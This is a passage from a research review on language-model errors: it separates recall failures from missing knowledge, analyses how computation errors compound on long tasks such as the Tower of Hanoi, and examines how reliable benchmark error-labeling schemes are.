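In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026), Kim, Gal and colleagues sorted errors by whether they persisted when the question was reworded. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B each question in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and five sampling settings. If any version produced the right answer, they called the original error a "semantic illusion". If every version produced a confident wrong answer, they called it a "confabulation". A third group contained questions that the model never answered correctly but expressed uncertainty about at least once.

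Across ten paraphrases, 62% of the errors disappeared in at least one version and 36% persisted. When one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know", the share of persistent confident errors fell to 4%, and the share where the model expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. The models could apparently signal many of their gaps in knowledge but seldom did so unless invited.

The researchers then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting false answers, giving each method only the original question. Methods that rely on the model's uncertainty corrected 29.5% of the errors they flagged that rewording could remove, but only 3.9% of those that persisted after rewording. Methods that supply outside knowledge corrected only about 20% of the persistent errors they flagged. Outside knowledge should be the right remedy for these errors, but it helps only if it includes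 the missing fact.

The 62% probably overestimates recall failures. For a typical question in this group, only about 17% of the paraphrases produced the right answer in Gemma and 13% in Llama. The researchers checked that the paraphrases didn't give the answer away, but a correct answer could still be a guess. More paraphrases can only reduce the share of persistent errors, so the researchers describe it as an upper bound on the knowledge that a model can't reach. The share of missing facts could be higher, because one lucky guess is enough to stop a question from counting as a persistent error.

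### Errors made with high certainty

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that models are often certain even when they fail to recall a fact. They again selected facts that a model had produced six times out of six, and then changed the prompt. One new prompt imitated a child asking for help with a school project. They measured certainty in three ways, including the probability of the first token of the answer, and chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

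Between 10% and 40% of the errors on known facts were above the certainty threshold. For the base version of Mistral 7B, that threshold was a probability of only 0.5. But in the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% of the errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. Gemma 2's certainty in its errors was at least as high with 27 billion weights as with 9 billion.

These high-certainty errors recurred across prompts more often than chance would predict. When certainty was measured by first-token probability, the errors under the child's prompt and those under another prompt overlapped by 18% to 36%, compared with 3% to 13% for random sets of errors of the same size. Methods that withhold an answer when the model is uncertain let many of these errors through. An overseer can't assume that a confident wrong answer comes from a false belief stored in the model, because the same model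 may have the right answer too.

### Lucky guesses and missed facts

All these studies infer what a model has stored from what it produces, so their labels depend on how many times they ask. If a model gives the right answer with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails all n attempts with probability

(1 − p)^n

A model that produces a fact in one of every ten attempts, on average, has a 53% chance of never producing it in six attempts. Simhi and colleagues would often have classified such a fact as unknown in their study.

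More attempts reduce this problem but also produce more lucky guesses. If a question asks for a year and the model picks at random from 50 plausible ones, the probability that it is right at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The high pass@k values that Gekhman and colleagues report must include some such guesses. They compared both modes at the same k, which helps, but reasoning might also produce more varied guesses.

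Calderon and colleagues tested this possibility. Greater variety would increase the number of questions with at least one right answer, but not the number with nearly all answers right. In most of the models trained to reason, both numbers rose, so luck can't explain the whole gain. In the Gemma models, which were only told to think step by step, the first number rose but the second fell. Some of the facts that these models appeared to recover may therefore have been guesses.

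Consistent answers don't prove knowledge either. A model that always guesses the most common option will repeat a lucky guess six times out of six. When Simhi and colleagues varied the number of attempts, the randomness and the worked examples, their "known" and "unknown" labels agreed about 93% of the time on average, which shows that the labels are repeatable but not that they are correct. They estimated that only about 5% of questions fell between known and unknown, but their published counts include only about 23,000 of 30,000 TriviaQA questions, so the group they set aside may have been larger.

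Eight answers per question were enough to keep the overall percentages in Calderon's study stable to within about half a point, but they are less reliable for judging a single fact. A model that answers a question correctly 40% of the time will get at least five of eight answers right, and so pass the test, about 17% of the time.

Sampling can also miss facts the model has stored. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes cases in which a model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet scored it above every wrong answer the researchers compared it with. The usual tests would classify these facts as missing.

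Strict marking also makes some answers look like recall failures when they aren't. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 questions that, according to an exact-match grader, a model had answered correctly before further training and incorrectly afterwards. In 77.3% of cases, the problem was the format or length of the answer. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues filtered their data for such problems and removed between 10% and 45% of the apparent errors. Their filter was deliberately harsh, but the earlier study had no such filter, so its figure of 4% to 24% is probably somewhat too high.

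### When retrieval is the right remedy

Missing facts call for retrieval, the usual remedy for factual errors, but rewording alone can correct some recall failures. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend trying other wordings before adding outside knowledge. They reviewed 91 papers on hallucination, the common term for fluent false answers, and found that most of the papers that called for outside knowledge had never tested whether rewording would remove the error.

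This advice is easier to follow in an experiment than in practice. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could see which wording had worked. An overseer who doesn't know the right answers has to choose among several different ones.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, show why a model can't always choose the right beginning of an answer itself. They gave 16 open models only the first token of the right answer, which corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token. Some of these corrections may be guesses from the clue, as when someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" guesses Paris. The researchers therefore compared the right first token with a wrong one that was about equally probable and began the same type of answer. Four models continued the right one more confidently on 60% to 67% of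 questions, where chance would give 50%, so they had a limited ability to recognize the right beginning. When Llama 3.1 8B had to find the beginning on its own, it usually preferred its original wrong answer. Sok and colleagues conclude that choosing among possible beginnings will need outside evidence, such as retrieval.

Retrieval therefore remains a sensible remedy for a factual error even when the model has stored the fact, though how well it works depends on what the search finds. But correcting an answer through retrieval doesn't show that the fact was missing from the model. A developer who assumes it was missing may add training data or build a larger model, when the model instead needs training that helps it recall what it has already stored.

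## How often do models fail when the facts and the method are given?

To measure computation errors separately from knowledge errors, researchers put the facts and the method in the prompt, so the model only has to carry out the steps. Models then rarely fail at a single easy step, but a long task gives them many chances to make a mistake. In one experiment with models that answered without reasoning, even the best made at least one mistake in 15 additions more than half the time.

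### Adding numbers from a dictionary

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers, added them to a running total that started at 0, and reported the new total. If "apple" stands for 17 and "river" for −5, the correct replies to "apple" and then "river" are 17 and 12. The model was given both the facts (the dictionary) and the plan (which words to look up), so a wrong total comes from a mistake in looking up a number or adding it.

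The researchers measured accuracy in two ways. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistakes so far. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the latest update is right, even if the model started from a wrong total. A model that replies 18 and then 13 has failed the task, but its second turn counts as correct.

The first experiment used seven open models with 4 to 32 billion weights. The models received one word per turn and could not write out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but task accuracy fell quickly, and even the best model, Qwen3-32B, was below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task required no stored facts. The models were much more accurate when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them than when they had to do both.

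In another experiment, the researchers gave all the words in one turn and searched for the longest list that a model could add correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six words. Models trained to reason did far better. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Newer models have since replaced all four, so these figures are only of historical interest. The test is also easier than the list lengths suggest, because a model can add numbers in any order and doesn't have to work through them one step at a time.

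### How small errors compound

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and it never recovers from a mistake. It then completes n steps with probability pⁿ. To find the length it completes with probability s, set pⁿ = s and take logarithms:

n = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
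| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When p, the accuracy on a single step, is close to 1, the task length a model can complete half the time is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step. A model that makes a tenth as many errors can therefore complete tasks ten times as long, but a test of single steps would barely show the improvement. Under this formula, GPT-5's 2,176 words correspond to one error in about 9,750 steps, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 120 words to one in about 540. Both models would score above 99.8% on single steps.

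Sinha and colleagues offer the formula as an illustration, and their results differ from it. If a model had a constant accuracy of 99% per step, its accuracy over the whole task would fall below 50% at 69 turns. Qwen3-32B fell below 50% within 15 turns, even though it started with nearly perfect accuracy. Accuracy per turn declined as the runs went on.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) allows for this with an error rate that rises with the number of steps already taken, d:

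ε(d) = ε₀ + γd/L

Here ε₀ is the error rate at the start, and γ/L sets how quickly it rises. If the errors are small, the probability of completing n steps is then roughly

exp(−ε₀n − γn²/2L)

The first term is ordinary compounding. The second grows with the square of the task length, so it matters little in short tasks but could dominate in long ones. Its effect was modest over the range the researchers measured, up to 60 steps.

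Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, fitted pⁿ to the results of five older models on tasks of 5 to 50 steps. They expected it to overestimate success on long tasks, because one error corrupts the text on which later steps depend. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the formula worked well on a task of updating seven variables, predicting 52% accuracy at 50 steps when the model scored 55%. On a task of rearranging a 3 × 3 grid, it predicted 48% at 10 steps and 2.5% at 50, while the model scored 25% and 10%. The formula therefore overestimated accuracy on short grid tasks and underestimated it on long ones, though the figures are imprecise because there were only 40 trials at each length.

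Some of the successes on long tasks were probably luck, since 14.5% of correct final answers across the benchmark had a mistake in the working.

### Do earlier mistakes cause new ones?

Turn accuracy might fall because the text gets longer or because it contains more mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when the history contained no errors, the smaller models were less accurate than at the start, so length alone lowered their accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this second effect "self-conditioning" and suggest that it occurs because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

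Larger models did better on long tasks, but size didn't reduce self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion weights were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but got worse as the researchers added errors to it. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on didn't show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Removing the earlier turns also helped models without reasoning, but telling them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

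A model can also carry an old mistake forward without making a new one. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B a ledger with 400 records. For each record, the model had to write a counter, copy a code and add two numbers, or report that the code had appeared before. Over 8,000 steps, the model always got the counter right and got the code or the sum wrong about 0.4% of the time. Serval then changed the counter in one of the model's replies to 10 more than the true value. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong number, adding 1 correctly each time. When a reminder of the true count came before every record, the model returned to the true count within two steps.

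Irrelevant text can trigger such an error. When Serval inserted a block of unrelated prose and codes before each record, the counter went wrong in all 20 runs, but Serval detected no decline in copying or adding. An overseer who checked only the additions would have found little wrong with those ledgers.

The evidence on newer models is thinner. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that wrong answers earlier in a conversation can cause a model to make mistakes even on problems it otherwise answers confidently. The researchers compared accuracy on spatial puzzles with and without two earlier mistakes in the conversation. The correlation between the two accuracy measures was 0.13 for GPT-4.1, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The mistakes seem to have changed which puzzles the model could solve much more for GPT-4.1 than for Gemini, but a correlation doesn't show how far accuracy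 fell.

Cleaning up the history may not be enough outside such experiments. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the original work on self-conditioning changed only the text. If a model has already written a wrong number to a file, deleting the mistake from the conversation doesn't correct the file.

### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

The best-known argument about these failures began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), in which Apple researchers tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made larger. Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size, which differed by model and puzzle. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limits.

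One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, a player swaps N red and N blue checkers along a line, which takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves. When Shojaee and colleagues put a solution algorithm for these two puzzles in the prompt, the models failed at about the same puzzle size as they had without it. They took this as further evidence of a limit on the models' ability to reason and to follow logical steps.

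Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, made three main objections.

**Output limits** explain little of the models' failure. Lawsen argued that models reached their output limit, or stopped early to avoid a very long answer. But by Lawsen's own estimate, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 or 13 disks, and most models failed before nine. Shojaee and colleagues responded that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. An output limit would leave the list of moves unfinished, but it wouldn't make the fortieth move illegal. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at around eight disks.

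In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another pair's agent unless their own agent is there. Critics correctly objected that the Apple researchers had included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, and the researchers later dropped them. But most of their models had already failed with three pairs, where a solution takes 11 moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, and had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The difficulty therefore didn't depend mainly on the number of moves. The models weren't given an algorithm for River Crossing, so these failures may have been method errors.

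**Success with code.** When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, most of the programs were correct. Lawsen ran too few trials for a reliable figure, and the program is a textbook exercise that models may have memorized. Still, the result shows that the models could produce a correct method. Shojaee and colleagues replied that they had wanted to test reasoning without tools, much as a teacher may ask students to solve an integral by hand.

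The two sides disagree partly about whether carrying out a known procedure counts as reasoning. When a model has the right algorithm in its prompt and still makes a wrong move, the mistake is usually a computation error under this report's definitions. An overseer who mistook it for a method error might explain the algorithm again, but the Apple experiment suggests that this would not help.

Compounding also explains much of the sudden collapse. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so if S(N) is the probability of solving the puzzle with N disks,

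S(N + 1) = p · S(N)²

If p is close to 1, a model that solves 90% of puzzles at one size will solve about 81%, 66%, 43%, 19% and 3% at the next five. Its success rate falls sharply even though its accuracy per move stays the same. But a constant error rate doesn't fit all the results. A model with a 50% chance of making a mistake within 40 moves should fail about 40% of puzzles with five disks, which take 31 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost all of those, so its error rate per move must have been higher on the larger puzzles. Compounding errors also don't explain why the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles got harder.

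Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with the algorithm in the prompt and the disks relabeled at random, so that models couldn't recite a memorized solution. Accuracy collapsed again. They attribute this to small inaccuracies in how the model attends to earlier tokens, which add up until they push it to a wrong token. In their account, a task of length c succeeds with probability

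P(E₁² + … + E_q² < τ²)

where q is roughly the number of plausible wrong directions and τ is the threshold for a mistake. Each E is a random error with an average of zero and a typical size proportional to c. Accuracy then stays near 100% for short tasks before it falls.

This curve fitted most results from three 2025 models on eight tasks, and the researchers found that the simpler pⁿ formula fitted poorly. The curve failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but it fitted once the prompt made the model follow a set procedure. The good fit doesn't prove the explanation, because a version in which errors grow only with the square root of the length fitted about as well.

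### Steps that a model keeps getting wrong

If errors are random, repetition can remove them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. They made a separate request for each move, gave the model only the current position and the strategy, and repeated the request until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and there is one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

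pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.9 and k = 3, this is 99.9%. But with p = 0.4 it is 23%, and more votes lower it further.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting, on Checker Jumping, giving them the full strategy but no tools. The models were almost always right on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few. Typically, GPT-5.2 added one checker too many to a long row of the same color, and o4-mini left one out. Voting didn't help on these moves because the model kept giving the same wrong answer.

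Average accuracy hides consistent failure on a single move. Suppose a model always makes 194 of the 195 moves in a puzzle correctly and always fails the other one. It never solves the puzzle, but its average accuracy is 99.5%, from which the formula pⁿ predicts success in 37% of attempts.

Pushkin and Abbé partly solved the problem by having the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its votes on the next move disagreed. A move that was hard to get right from one position was often easier in a sequence that began a move earlier. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved all its puzzles with 13 to 16 checkers of each color and 80% of those with 17, which take 323 moves. The models in the Apple study had failed at about four of each color, or 24 moves. The comparison favors GPT-5.2 because it had much more help, but it shows that the 2025 results weren't a fixed limit. The method used an extreme number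 of tokens, about 43.5 million for each puzzle with 17 checkers of each color.

The hard moves differed considerably from model to model. An overseer who checks a calculation by rerunning the same model may therefore get the same wrong answer each time, and has a better chance of catching the mistake with a different model.

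## What do benchmark error analyses count, and can their labels be trusted?

Benchmark error analyses count the labels that people or models give to a sample of wrong answers. The labels help developers find mistakes to investigate, but the percentages depend heavily on the labeling rules. A label such as "lack of knowledge" is also rarely proof that the model had not stored a fact. In the experiments with dictionaries and puzzles, the researchers supplied the facts and often the method. Most benchmarks supply neither, so an analyst has to infer the cause of an error from the model's written reasoning.

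### GPT-4o's errors on MMLU-Pro

To make an error analysis, researchers sample a model's wrong answers, read the reasoning in each, label the cause, and report the share of each label. *MMMU* (2023), a benchmark of questions with images, did this for 150 wrong answers from GPT-4V and attributed 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to faulty reasoning.

*MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) did the same for GPT-4o, the best model it tested, on a benchmark of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. GPT-4o answered 72.6% correctly, and experts reviewed 120 randomly selected wrong answers.

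| Label | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 39% |
| Lack of specific knowledge | 35% |
| Calculation error | 12% |
| No option selected | 5% |
| Misunderstood question | 4% |
| Faulty text generation, wrong answer key or failure to extract the answer | 5% |

With only 120 answers in the sample, the shares for reasoning and knowledge each have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so the analysis can't show which was more common. The 12% for calculation represents about 14 answers, and the true share could plausibly be from 6% to 18%.

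These are also shares of errors, not of questions. GPT-4o got 27.4% of the questions wrong, so calculation errors affected only about 3% of all questions. A stronger model can make fewer errors of some type even if that type makes up a larger share of its errors. In *Measuring the Professional Educational Competence of Foundation Models* (2026), failures of basic recall and perception accounted for 46.6% of the errors of a model small enough to run on one chip, and for under 6% of a frontier model's. Gaps in subject knowledge were the largest single category for every model, at 32% to 40% of errors, but that doesn't mean the frontier model had as many gaps as the small one.

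### How common is faulty arithmetic?

Later analyses usually find that faulty arithmetic causes a minority of errors. For *SAHM* (2026), a benchmark of Arabic financial questions, two annotators with financial backgrounds attributed 70% of GPT-5's accounting errors to misunderstood or confused concepts and 20% to calculation.

Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026) examined many more answers in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*. They ran Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model, on the 5,000 test problems in MATH, which range from secondary school to early university level. After removing answers that were correct but written differently, they read the remaining 583 solutions and sorted the errors into 21 classes.

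Logical errors were the largest group, with 230 labels, followed by misunderstandings of the problem (185) and errors in arithmetic or algebra (135). Only 32 labels were for misremembered or confused mathematics. The most common single class, with 77 labels, was the misuse of a theorem, for example applying it to a problem that didn't meet its conditions. In one problem about an egg collection, the model correctly found that 157 eggs would satisfy two conditions about remainders. But it ignored a third condition, that there were at least 200 eggs, and so missed the right answer, 313.

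The researchers left out solutions that reached a 1,024-token limit without giving an answer. Long calculations are probably overrepresented among these solutions, so the figure for arithmetic may be too low.

They also turned eight of the classes into five reminders, such as checking that the solution uses every condition, and tested them on 4,300 MATH problems. Wrong answers fell by 3% for Llama and 36% for Qwen3-32B. However, two more general reminders produced most of Qwen's improvement. The researchers didn't label the new answers, so it isn't clear whether the reminders prevented the errors they targeted.

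Calculation errors are more common when the task is to follow a program. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) gave four reasoning models 427 short Python programs and asked for each program's output on various inputs. The models were right at least 85% of the time. They sorted the failures into nine categories and labeled 670 of 1,400 failures on valid inputs (48%) as "computation errors". In one of these, Gemini 2.5 Flash calculated 2 + 3 + 1 + (4/2) as 9 instead of 8 and carried the mistake into later steps.

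### The categories don't match

Researchers have no standard set of categories for errors. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) sorts failures by the type of reasoning and by whether they are fundamental, specific to an application or caused by small changes to the task. It doesn't distinguish missing knowledge from faulty computation. The table below matches the four kinds of error to the closest labels in three sets, and omits some of the smallest classes.

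| Kind of error | MMLU-Pro | Yoshida and colleagues | Abdollahi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge error or recall failure | Lack of specific knowledge (35%) | Misremembered theorems (19), confused concepts (13) | Misjudged built-in functions (55) |
| Method error | Misunderstood questions (4%), many of the reasoning errors (39%) | Misused theorems (77), unsuitable strategies (18), ignored, added or misinterpreted conditions (111) | Almost none, because the program supplies the method |
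| Computation error | Calculation errors (12%) | Wrong calculations (61), algebra slips (39), miscounting (31) | Computation (670), indexing (127), skipped statements (113), control flow (89) |
| No clear match | No option selected (5%) | Misread figures and tables (69), faulty inferences (57), wrong choice among derived answers (38), miscopied answers (37) | Misreported output (116), missing checks (99), misread input (97), hallucination (34) |

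None of the three analyses separates knowledge errors from recall failures. To do that, the researchers would have had to ask each model again under other conditions.

The code study uses the narrowest definition of "computation". This report also counts it as a computation error when a model reads the wrong item in a list, skips a statement or takes the wrong branch, because the model has the method in front of it and makes a mistake in following the steps. Including these failures raises the share of computation errors from 48% to 71%.

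Some individual labels also fit poorly. One model evaluated minus infinity plus infinity as 0, and the researchers labeled this a computation error, although the model has to know Python's convention that the result is a special value meaning "not a number". Another model gave the wrong MD5 hash, a code calculated from a piece of text. The researchers labeled this a misjudged built-in function, although producing a hash takes a long calculation.

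Misreading does not fit any of the four kinds, because the model gets a fact wrong even though it is in the input. Failing to finish does not fit either. For *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark, researchers inspected 25 mathematics and statistics questions that one version of a model answered correctly and its reasoning version answered incorrectly. In 18 of them, the reasoning version had stopped before settling on a final answer.

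Abdollahi and colleagues checked some of their labels by repairing the error. For 439 failures labeled as computation errors, they gave the model the correct part of its own reasoning and the correct result of the failed calculation. The model then answered 258 correctly. In some of the other 181, the original answer also contained another mistake, and in others the model made a new mistake or failed to use the corrected result. The label therefore often did not fully explain the wrong answer.

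### One wrong answer under different rules

A published example from MMLU-Pro shows how a labeling rule can change the count. Someone buys a car worth $1,650, pays $50 down, and then pays $1,840 in monthly installments over two years. The task is to find the annual interest rate, and the answer key gives 14.4%.

GPT-4o used $1,650 as the loan amount, although the down payment reduced it to $1,600. It wrote the standard loan formula and then stated that a financial calculator gives a monthly rate of about 1.25%. It multiplied this by 12 to get 15% and chose the nearest option, 15.2%. The annotators blamed the wrong loan amount and labeled the error a lack of financial knowledge.

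The monthly rate is also wrong. GPT-4o's own figures give about 0.89%, and the model seems to have invented the calculator result. If annotators label only the root cause of each wrong answer, this one counts as a knowledge error but not a calculation error. If they label every error, it counts as both.

Repairing the solution piece by piece leads to yet another label:

| Amount borrowed | How the rate is calculated | Annual rate | Nearest option |
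|---|---|---|---|
| $1,650 | GPT-4o's stated result | 15.0% | 15.2% |
| $1,650 | Loan formula, solved correctly | 10.7% | 10% |
| $1,600 | Loan formula, solved correctly | 13.8% | 13.3% |
| $1,650 | Answer key's formula | 14.0% | 14.4% |
| $1,600 | Answer key's formula | 14.4% | 14.4% |

Correcting both of GPT-4o's mistakes still leads to an option that the benchmark counts as wrong. The answer key uses a shortcut based on the total interest of $240:

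(2 × 12 × 240) / (1,600 × 25) = 14.4%

With this shortcut, even the wrong loan amount leads to the right option. The repair that changes the outcome is therefore to replace GPT-4o's formula with the shortcut, which would make this a method error. But GPT-4o's formula is the more accurate of the two, so an auditor could reasonably blame the answer key instead.

### Choices that change the percentages

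When a solution can have more than one label, an error category's percentage depends on whether it is calculated from solutions or labels. Yoshida and colleagues gave 634 labels to 583 solutions. Their 135 labels for arithmetic and algebra equal 23.2% of the number of solutions but 21.3% of the number of labels. Labeling instructions can also favor a category. For *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests long data-analysis tasks, researchers told the model that assigned the labels to lean toward including "statistical / domain reasoning error" for several types of mismatch, which makes that category more common.

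The first error in a solution isn't always the one that makes the answer wrong. Another MMLU-Pro question asks what force on a piston will make the water beneath it boil at 70°C. The reference solution subtracts the vapor pressure of water, 31.2 kPa, from the atmospheric pressure, 100 kPa. GPT-4o first gave the vapor pressure as 31.8 kPa and then added the two pressures. The wrong vapor pressure was harmless, because subtracting 31.8 leads to the same option. This failure would count as a wrong fact if the label went to the first error, but as a wrong method if it went to the error that changed the answer.

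Labeling a solution by its first error probably favors knowledge and method errors, because a solution usually states its facts and formula before it calculates. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) describes a similar order, checking whether GPT-4 had retrieved the right concepts, then whether it had turned them into the right equations, and then whether its algebra and arithmetic were correct. The paper reports 34 conceptual errors, 15 errors in the equations and 30 computation errors in 100 solutions. With one label per solution, a calculation error that followed a conceptual error would probably not be counted.

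Annotators can label similar mistakes differently. The MMLU-Pro experts labeled the addition of the two pressures a reasoning error. But when GPT-4o subtracted two refractive indices instead of dividing them in a question about a lens under water, they labeled the error a lack of knowledge. Both answers used the wrong operation in a physical formula.

Independent labeling would show how often such disagreements occur, but some agreement is due to chance. Two annotators who assigned labels at random in the proportions found for MMLU-Pro would agree on about 29% of answers. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this:

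κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the annotators agreed on 70% of answers, kappa would be about 0.58, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *SAHM* reports full agreement, but only after its two annotators had reviewed each error together and settled their differences. That figure doesn't show whether another pair would choose the same labels.

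Labeling errors with models is cheaper than with experts, but the models make mistakes too. For *TPS-CalcBench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, a model attributed about 18% of the errors it tagged to a wrong choice of formula. But many of the labeling model's responses hit a length limit and contained no labels, even for answers with low scores. In *LSR-Ben* (2026), general language models tended to be worst at detecting computation errors, so an analysis that relies on such models may undercount these errors.

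Every annotator, human or model, also relies on the written reasoning, which may be as unreliable as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it adds. A reader of GPT-4o's invented calculator result can see that the number is wrong but not how the model produced it.

### When the model was right

Some answers that an error analysis counts as wrong are correct. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists audit questions on which every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. On three benchmarks drawn from existing exercises and exams, the physicists attributed 148 of 152 cases to the benchmark or its grader and four to the model. In one case, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and the answer key gave √6P/18. The two are equal, but the automatic grader gave no credit.

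The audit may understate the model's errors. The physicists gave each case one label and checked the question and answer key first. If those were faulty, they recorded a benchmark error, even if the model had also made a mistake. For these three benchmarks, they also checked only answers marked wrong, as most error analyses do, so they would have missed right answers reached by wrong reasoning.

Faulty questions matter more as models improve. Suppose that a share f of a benchmark's questions is faulty and the model always gets a wrong mark on them, and that it makes real mistakes on a share e. The proportion of apparent errors that are the benchmark's fault is then

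f / (f + e)

If 3% of a benchmark's questions are faulty, they cause about one in nine of the apparent errors made by a model that makes real mistakes on 24% of the questions, but three in four for a model that makes real mistakes on 1%. Anyone analyzing a strong model's errors therefore has to check the answer key first.

### Scoring each step

Some researchers score the steps of every answer, right or wrong, instead of labeling each wrong answer. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) proposes two scores. The first, the Knowledge Index, is the share of steps in an answer whose medical claims agree with textbooks. GPT-4o splits the answer into steps, looks up each step's claim in the textbooks, and judges whether the two agree.

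The second score, Information Gain, measures how much the reasoning helps a separate model predict the right answer. It uses perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the right answer is, where 1 means that the model was certain of it. If PPLᵢ is the perplexity after step i of t steps, the score is the average fall per step:

ΔI = (1/t) Σ (PPLᵢ₋₁ − PPLᵢ) = (PPL₀ − PPLₜ) / t

The intermediate values cancel, so the Information Gain for a whole answer depends only on the first perplexity, the last one and the number of steps. If perplexity falls from 9 to 1, Information Gain is 2 for a four-step answer and 1 for an eight-step answer. The researchers found that training on worked examples lowered Information Gain by 38.9% on average, and they interpret this as worse reasoning. The drop may be partly due to the trained models writing more steps, which the researchers also observed.

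On four of five medical benchmarks, accuracy correlated more strongly with the Knowledge Index than with Information Gain. But the experiments covered only variants of two related models with 7 billion weights, so the correlations are based on little data. The researchers also had no Knowledge Index for mathematics.

The two scores can help an evaluator find false claims and unproductive reasoning, but neither identifies the cause of a wrong answer. In one example, a model got every medical fact in its reasoning right but recommended a drug without considering a safer one. A step can also raise Information Gain while relying on a false fact.

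The Knowledge Index can't detect a fact that the model left out. Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding*, address this with a reference list of facts for each MMLU question, about 112,000 in all, which they collected from four strong models. They then calculate

knowledge precision = correct facts used / all facts used

knowledge recall = reference facts used / all reference facts

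Llama 3 8B's correct answers had 98.6% precision and 87.0% recall, while its wrong answers had 81.1% precision and 76.0% recall. Low precision suggests false or misapplied facts, and low recall suggests omitted ones. In one comparison, however, a model used all seven reference facts correctly but chose the wrong option, while another model used three of the seven and chose the right one.

The reference lists have errors too. GPT-4o, with web search, judged 94.1% of about 4,000 facts to be true, and the researchers reviewed 100 of the facts it rejected and found that only 33 were false. But one false entry appears in their own example, a problem about water dripping from a cone. The list gives the derivative of the volume with respect to height as (π/3)r², which treats the radius as constant. The radius shrinks as the water level falls, so the correct value is πr². A model that used the listed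 formula would get a rate three times too large. The lists may also contain mistakes from MMLU. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors.

Hwang and colleagues tested their diagnosis by giving Llama 3 8B the facts it had omitted or misapplied and asking the failed questions again. It then correctly answered 66.2% of the questions where it had misapplied a fact. As with retrieval, this doesn't show that the model lacked the facts, and it may have used some of them without writing them down. Many of the supplied entries also describe a method, such as applying the chain rule, so they could have corrected a method error rather than filled a gap in knowledge.

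## What do calculators, code and search repair?

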